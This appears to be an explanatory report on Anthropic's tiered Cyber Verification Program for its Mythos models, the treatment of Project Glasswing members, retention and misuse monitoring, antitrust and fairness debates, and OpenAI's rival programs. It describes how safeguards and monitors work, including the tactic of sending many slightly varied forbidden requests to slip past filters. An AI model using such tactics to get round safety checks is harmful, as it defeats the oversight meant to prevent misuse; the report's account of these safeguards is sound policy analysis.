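All three tiers of the CVP include Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but they differ in how much the safeguards allow. The table follows Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, as of December 2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, writing detection rules, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and other attack tools | Authorized test attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
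| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login, the same key rule, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | All Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
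| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but high demand is causing delays | None |

In the upper two tiers, the user limit includes every administrator of the organization in Claude Console, the control panel for customers who connect their own software to the models. If an organization exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people. Only people on the team named in the application can join.

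Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access also have to show that they test systems by attacking them. A testing firm needs one of several proofs, such as a professional accreditation or a recent CVE credited to it. A smaller firm without any of these can show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. A company's own red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the company's systems approves every test in advance.

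Anthropic relies partly on organizations to attest to their security controls, but it can check some of those controls itself. For example, a Claude Console workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements.

The help page is also inconsistent about those settings. An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request, and anyone who steals it can use the model until the key expires. In its list of requirements for the upper tiers, Anthropic asks organizations to replace their keys at least every seven days, but its setup instructions for Claude Console require them to turn keys off. An applicant would be wise to prepare for the stricter rule.

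The rules for Defense Access will also become stricter on December 15, 2026. Users will need a phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key that does not work on a fake website. Programs will no longer be able to use long-lived API keys, and Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a service the customer already trusts and receives a credential that soon expires. The change will make stolen credentials much less useful, which is important because Defense Access is the only tier with no default limit on users.

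### What no tier allows

Anthropic prohibits these activities in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious purpose

Anthropic's general Usage Policy also applies, and approval does not loosen safeguards in other fields, such as biology. A team with Specialized Access may look for a way into a power company's control system if the company authorizes the test, but it may not use what it finds to damage the equipment.

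On December 8, Anthropic prohibited users from developing new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends the ban to solving the mathematical problems underlying that cryptography. The new safeguards cover Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and apply to CVP members too. Anthropic expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, but warned that they might block some harmless research in number theory and the design of new cryptography. Members can still look for bugs in cryptographic code, so the ban should not prevent discoveries like the forged-certificate flaw in wolfSSL.

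### What happened to Glasswing members

Glasswing members did not have to apply again. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, they would keep their existing terms for the models they already used and move to a tier of the new program for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic called this "the relevant new program tier" in one passage. In another it named Specialized Access, as it did in its October notice on the Glasswing launch page. The two passages probably don't conflict, because the first covers Glasswing members and members of the old CVP, who would not all belong in the same tier, while the second covers only Glasswing members.

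A member can therefore be subject to its unpublished contract for Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 and, at the same time, to the tier's rules for newer models. If a large company had 200 engineers using Mythos 5 under the old contract, a limit of 25 users would allow only 25 of them to use a newer model. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it applies the limit to former Glasswing members.

Specialized Access is also an odd match for many Glasswing members. Anthropic reserves the tier for teams that need to carry out high-risk attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers, and it tells other applicants that most infrastructure organizations working on defense don't need it. Glasswing members had mostly used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic seems to have placed them in the highest tier because it had already vetted them and given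 them a model with few restrictions, not because their work required it.

Anthropic promised that members would not need reapproval "for current models", but the promise did not cover later ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a month later and added it to every tier. By December it had removed all mention of Glasswing from the help page, so it is unclear whether members had to do anything to get the new model.

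### Who decides, and why Anthropic may refuse

Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access in depth "in collaboration with the US government". It does not specify on its help page which agency takes part, what the officials look for, or who decides if they and the company disagree. It describes no such review for the other two tiers, although they include the same Mythos models. The government's role in admissions is thus narrower than in June, when the Commerce Department approved a list of organizations for Mythos 5 as a whole. A foreign company may be able to get the model through Defense Access without US officials seeing its application. Anthropic wrote in October that it was working with the government to make more organizations, in the US and abroad, eligible for the top tier.

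In October, Anthropic also listed the considerations that could lead it to turn an organization away:

- **The work.** An organization whose main business is not defense may not be eligible.
- **Identity.** Anthropic has to be able to confirm who the organization is and what it does.
- **Location and law.** Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the model's capabilities to another use, or whether a government could force the organization to give up access.
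- **The final customer.** Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the risk that they will pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses.
- **The tier.** Requirements rise with the level of access.

The fourth consideration is a reason for caution, not a ban. The December page even has separate requirements for government red teams that want to apply. Anthropic seems to want to prevent a contractor from getting the model for defense and then using it to supply attack tools to a government.

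The third could exclude a security firm with excellent staff and a clean record because it is based in a country whose intelligence services can demand access to its systems. Anthropic did not name any such countries.

The December version of the page no longer includes this list, though Anthropic has not announced that it changed its criteria. A rejected applicant can keep using the public models and any lower tier it qualified for, and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

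### What Anthropic keeps, and who can opt out

By default, everyone in the CVP must let Anthropic or a cloud provider store their requests and the model's answers. For Mythos models, this data is kept for at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. After that, the system deletes it automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

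Anthropic wants the records because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each version might look like an ordinary failed request, but together they show what the person is trying to do. Anthropic's staff cannot read the records by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automatic system flags possible harm, and each access is logged in a form the reviewers cannot alter.

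Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the CVP with no data retention, as long as the work is internal.

For others, Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer will be able to keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Automated systems will still search them for signs of misuse, but warnings will go to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. More than 100 customers helped design the system. One of them, the financial technology company FIS, said in its statement that it was testing models on its own systems through Glasswing. Anthropic aimed to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available in the fall, but in early December the CVP page still described this as upcoming.

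The design should work well against a thief with a stolen password or an employee who breaks the rules, since the customer wants to catch both. It offers less protection if the customer's managers are responsible for the misuse, because they control the people who read the warnings.

Because of the retention rule, only organizations with an exemption can use the CVP on Amazon Bedrock. The program normally requires human review of automatic safety flags, which Bedrock does not yet allow.

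### Working for customers

Approval for the CVP covers an organization's work on its own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent searches for bugs that it reports responsibly. An organization needs separate approval for each service or product in which it uses the models for customers. Anthropic can remove organizations from the program if they go ahead without that approval.

| Type of offering | What the customer gets | Status in December |
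|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the provider's staff have produced and reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Results from a defensive tool the customer cannot direct freely | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | A tool that lets the customer give the model instructions, for example | Not available |

This applies the August distinction between findings and direct access to other companies' products. In October, Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services, and it opened the second category within two months. It aims to decide on applications of either type in about a week.

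### A hospital network and CrowdStrike

A hypothetical American hospital network with fifteen people on its security team had no way to apply for Mythos Preview in April. The original CVP could have given it looser safeguards, but not access to Mythos. Its first realistic chance to join Glasswing came in June, when the new members included healthcare organizations, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported.

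In December the hospital network applies for Defense Access. It gives its registration details, describes its security work and attests that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys every week. If Anthropic meets its target, the team gets an answer in two days and can then ask Mythos 5.2 to analyze a suspicious file from a nurse's computer. All fifteen people can use it, but from December 15 they have to meet the stricter login rules.

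A file from a hospital computer may contain patient records. Anthropic tells customers that have agreements with it under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, to check which setups those agreements cover for these models. The hospital network also has to accept data retention unless it has an exemption.

Defense Access does not let the team carry out a simulated attack on the hospitals' network. That would take Red Team Access, which requires an in-house testing team with a record of such work. Most hospitals hire outside testers. In that case, the testing firm has to apply for Red Team Access itself and then get approval to offer the test as a managed service. The hospitals would receive a report of the weaknesses but would not use the model.

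CrowdStrike, one of the founding members, already had Mythos Preview in April for defensive work, including test attacks, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block its requests. Anthropic published no limit on the number of users and no rules on offering the model's work to customers, although CrowdStrike's contract may have contained both.

By December, CrowdStrike has Specialized Access to the newer models without having applied for it, and its old terms still cover the older ones. If the usual limit applies, only 25 of its employees can use the newer models at that level. Anthropic advises organizations with several tiers to reserve the highest tier for the few people whose work is still blocked in Red Team Access, so most of CrowdStrike's security staff would probably use a lower tier.

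The rules on customers now affect CrowdStrike more than the hospital network. If CrowdStrike's staff use Mythos 5.2 to investigate a break-in at the hospitals, the company needs approval for a managed service. If it builds the model into Falcon to send the hospital network automatic alerts, it needs approval for a constrained product. CrowdStrike cannot yet sell the hospital network a version of Falcon that lets the security team put its own questions to Mythos, although that team can now get the model directly from Anthropic.

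## Was it fair to give these organizations a head start?

Anthropic had a good reason to give Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders before anyone else. Its decision to pick that group privately, without published criteria, is harder to justify. Most objections to Project Glasswing are stronger as criticisms of how Anthropic chose the members than of the delay for everyone else.

### Why Anthropic started with large suppliers

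A search for flaws protects far more people if a supplier does it than if one of its customers does. When Google repairs a flaw in Chrome, the browser updates itself on billions of devices. A hospital that found the same flaw could only report it to Google and wait. In an April essay on Schneier on Security, two critics of the project, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie, called early access for the largest vendors sensible because it lets them patch before attackers catch up.

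Large suppliers also employ engineers who can fix what the model finds. Volunteer maintainers were already struggling with the reports they had. If a thousand more organizations had been scanning open-source code, the same few people would have had even more reports to sort.

Every additional organization with access also gives a thief or a dishonest employee another chance to get hold of the model. Suppose each organization has the same small probability *p* of a leak during the head start, independently of the others. With *n* organizations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values of *p* below are invented to show how the risk grows with *n*.

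| Organizations | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.5% | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

The risk rises quickly with the number of users, but careful vetting can offset much of the increase. In this example, a thousand well-protected organizations pose less risk than 200 careless ones. A short list doesn't rule out unauthorized access, since a few people got access to Mythos Preview without permission around the launch.

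*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) estimates how long a head start should last by treating the release of an AI model as a game. The developer first chooses how long defenders have the model to themselves, and an attacker then responds. A longer wait gives defenders time to fix more flaws but delays the benefits of a public release. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the paper estimates that the best wait is about 168 days, with attacks about a fifth less frequent than after an immediate public release.

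Anthropic began taking applications for a Mythos model on October 6, 182 days after the launch. The close match with the calculated delay is probably a coincidence, because the calculation assumes only two vulnerabilities and depends on rough estimates of costs. The calculation supports a delay of months, but it does not help decide which defenders should get access first.

### Did the group break competition law?

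On April 22, the antitrust expert Madhavi Singh argued in the online publication ProMarket that Glasswing risked violating Section 1 of the US Sherman Act. The section prohibits agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade, such as cartels. Singh argued that members might share information in ways that weakened competition, or might be acting together to shut out companies outside the group.

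The second claim depends on who decided to exclude rivals. A company can generally choose its own customers, and if Anthropic alone decided who got Mythos Preview, there was no agreement to keep rivals out. If Google or Microsoft had joined on condition that a competitor stayed out, a court might treat that as an illegal boycott. Most public information suggests that Anthropic decided alone, although AWS described the cautious release as a joint decision.

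Whether companies can legally share information depends mostly on what they share. If Cisco and Palo Alto Networks used a security project to exchange prices or product plans, they could break the law even without agreeing on a price. Telling each other about a bug in a shared library is legally much safer. A 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission accepts properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a research group that favors free markets, pointed out that the statement still stands but covers mainly technical details, such as the signs of a known attack. Glasswing members also promised to share "best practices", which is a broad term, and their contracts are not public.

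Singh gave two examples of companies that might gain an unfair advantage. One was Google, which could secure its browser before its rivals. This example is weak because Apple and Microsoft were also founding members, Mozilla had access too, and many smaller browsers use Google's code and receive its fixes. The other example, CrowdStrike, is stronger because smaller security companies compete with it directly, and a company that sells protection can advertise both its early access and the flaws it has fixed. Singh wanted to ensure that members used the model only to make systems more resilient, not to improve what they sell. These uses are hard to separate for CrowdStrike because fixing flaws in its Falcon software also makes it a better product.

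Companies excluded from Glasswing soon had an alternative in Daybreak, the security program OpenAI launched on May 11. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists Fortinet and Zscaler among the launch partners, alongside the Glasswing members Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare. Fortinet competes with Palo Alto Networks in firewalls. Glasswing members were therefore free to work with Anthropic's main rival, and at least some of their competitors could get advanced models elsewhere. Anthropic also loosened the confidentiality terms in May and added about 150 organizations in June, which further weakened the case that the head start was unfair.

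The Competitive Enterprise Institute cited Singh's warning in comments to the two antitrust agencies, but used it to argue for a safe harbor (conduct they promise not to challenge) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. It quoted Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would deny such protection to rules that exclude others without a "technical or investment-based justification". The danger of misuse is a technical reason to keep the list short, but it would not justify leaving out another security company as trustworthy as CrowdStrike.

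The International Center for Law & Economics noted that US courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. Until 2024, federal antitrust agencies also had guidelines under which they generally presumed a collaboration lawful if its members had no more than 20% of each affected market. AWS, Microsoft and Google together have far more than 20% of the cloud market, so Glasswing would probably have needed a full analysis even under those guidelines. The security benefits would count in its favor in such an analysis.

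No antitrust regulator appears to have acted against Glasswing. The antitrust disputes Anthropic faced in September concerned a proposal by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies coordinate to slow development. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to do so. That week, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while asking for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

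The lawsuit may make companies less willing to follow Singh's recommendation to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains whether the department would challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued several quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. For Glasswing, the process could have set limits on what members exchanged and how long their exclusive access lasted. Anthropic has not announced that it asked for a letter. Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs in the slowdown case use Amodei's remark that a waiver would be necessary as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Companies may therefore worry that asking for a letter would count against them later.

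### Did patches protect those who had to wait?

Small companies, volunteer maintainers and most of the world's banks and governments had to wait for others to find and fix flaws in the software they used. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that the Glasswing companies' vulnerability disclosures nearly doubled in March, when launch partners were already using the model. By June, they were more than four times the 2025 average.

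Disclosing more flaws can hurt outsiders, because a patch can show attackers how to break into systems that do not have it yet. A small shop whose staff use iPhones and Chrome is fairly safe, because the fixes arrive automatically. A small town with an old router has to learn about the flaw, find someone to install the patch and take its network offline. For that town, publishing the flaw can be worse than keeping it secret, as long as attackers do not find it on their own.

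But attackers probably would have found many of these flaws eventually. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within a year, and some flaws had already gone unfixed for decades. So the town's realistic alternative was an attack before anyone had a patch. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the flaws credited to Anthropic, which is encouraging, but that count covers only detected attacks and leaves out most flaws that members found in their own products.

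*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a patch protects people only after someone has tested, distributed and installed it. It proposes judging a restricted release by how long it takes different defenders to get an adequate substitute, how much protection is installed as a result, and how many attackers would be helped only by an easy public release. There is plenty of evidence about the flaws found through Glasswing, but much less about patches installed outside the member organizations.

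Members' patches also don't protect software that only an excluded organization uses. Schneier and Lie worried about industrial equipment, medical devices and regional banks' systems. They expected the model to do worse on such software without help because its training had included less of it. An attacker who knew the equipment well could supply the missing knowledge, while engineers who might defend the equipment had no access to the model. They recommended giving access to academic researchers and specialists in these fields. Anthropic admitted power, water and healthcare organizations in June, two months after the launch, and others could apply from October. In the meantime, an excluded organization could check its own code with a public model, which was weaker but still useful.

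Foreign governments had less control over their access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to the best AI models is becoming part of a country's cyber defense, and that others can revoke it. The US export-control order in June showed how quickly this could happen. Companies in China and Russia could not join because Anthropic's existing rules excluded them. They still benefited from Glasswing because they received members' patches for Windows, Linux and other shared software.

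### Should a company have made the choice?

Schneier and Lie objected that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic has limited staff, money and expertise, so it will miss things. If it overlooks the software that runs a hospital, the patients suffer the consequences, although they had no say. Schneier and Lie wrote that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly, but they argued that no company should have this much power, however good its intentions. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes the related criticism that keeping a model closed reduces the risk of misuse but leaves defenders dependent on the developer's private decisions.

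The best defense of the head start is that someone had to choose the organizations quickly, and in April no public body existed to do it. Creating one could have taken longer than the head start lasted. The US government did not clearly do better when it became involved. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreign users and then approved an unpublished list of American organizations.

This reply explains why Anthropic made the first selection, but not why it kept its criteria private. Publishing the criteria would not have helped attackers, and it would have let excluded companies see what they lacked and outsiders check whether Anthropic applied the same test to its investors and their competitors. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, none of which would have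 required a public body to choose the members. Anthropic has since published detailed figures for its open-source scan, but it decides what to include.

Anthropic does not appear to have set up the independent body it suggested in April. Two newer organizations have taken on part of the wider task. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June, coordinates reports of flaws in open-source software. On July 14, the White House announced a public-private clearinghouse that will verify and rank AI-assisted findings and pass them to those who defend the government and critical infrastructure. Both deal with flaws already found, and neither is meant to choose who can use Mythos. Anthropic still makes that choice, with the US government's help for the highest access tier.

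### Was the restriction marketing?

Calling a product too dangerous to sell can be good publicity. Singh recalled that OpenAI had given a similar warning about GPT-2, but the large-scale harms did not follow after its release. Schneier and Lie noted that the security company AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This suggests that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's lead. But a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown that it exists, and Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to write complete exploits.

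In June, Anthropic blocked high-risk cybersecurity work in Fable 5, the public version of its new model, which gave security professionals a reason to use a competitor's model. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if it had invented the danger as a sales pitch.

The June release also suggests that a shortage of computing power, which White House officials suspected in April, was not the only reason for limiting access. A shortage would explain the small number of users, but not why Anthropic blocked some of the model's hacking abilities when it later offered the model to everyone.

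CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained more visibly from membership. Their shares had fallen after the leak in March, then rose when Anthropic announced Glasswing and named both companies as partners. Investors probably decided that the companies could use the technology instead of losing business to it, though other news may also have affected the share prices that day.

This gain supports Singh's concern that Glasswing favored established security companies. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a rise in another company's share price does not directly benefit Anthropic. The project did bring Anthropic the public support of some of the world's best-known companies about seven months before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic could have wanted that publicity and also believed the model was dangerous.

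### How OpenAI gave access

On April 14, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI announced an expansion of Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which defenders prove their identity to get models that refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had written that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's Daybreak program followed in May.

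| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 7 | Before April 14, when OpenAI expanded it | May 11 |
| Who could get in | Organizations that Anthropic chose; open-source maintainers could apply separately | Individuals and organizations that passed checks | Companies could request a scan; security companies could apply to become partners |
| What they received | Direct use of Mythos Preview, without blocking by classifiers | GPT-5.4-Cyber in April; GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards by May | Scans, and OpenAI's models in security companies' products |
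| Scale | About 50 organizations in April, about 200 in June | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned | 16 security providers in a later partnership program |

OpenAI also kept its most permissive model for a small group of approved users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a known flaw in a popular web programming tool. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw. The Trusted Access version writes one so that a defender can check whether a patch works, but will not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber does both. OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger identity checks.

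The difference between versions could be large. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, introduced later, completed 95% of the requests in one test, while the company's Sol model completed 1.5%, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, but thought it crucial to give more defenders access.

OpenAI also reached some defenders that Glasswing had missed. The lead developer of curl, who never got to use Mythos Preview, could get help through Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security company Trail of Bits. Curl was one of more than 30 open-source projects that had agreed to take part, according to ITPro. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reported that OpenAI later committed $1 billion to Daybreak, mainly for defenders with few resources. That is ten times the value of the usage credits Anthropic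 offered in April.

OpenAI's programs show that an AI company can accept applications from strangers and check who they are, but not that Anthropic could safely have done the same with Mythos Preview in April. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites independent evaluations in which Mythos Preview outperformed the best public models by a wide margin, so each additional user may have posed a greater risk. Showing that OpenAI's approach was as safe would also require figures on how often approved users misused each company's models.

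Anthropic's later decisions are better evidence that a closed list was not needed for long. By December, individual researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2, a newer model than the one Anthropic had reserved for about 50 organizations in April. Anthropic had had more time to develop safeguards by then, so this does not mean it should have admitted thousands of people at the start. But even in April, it could have published its criteria and invited applications for a limited number of places. Staff would have had to spend time reviewing applications and turn many applicants away, but no more organizations would have had access to the model.
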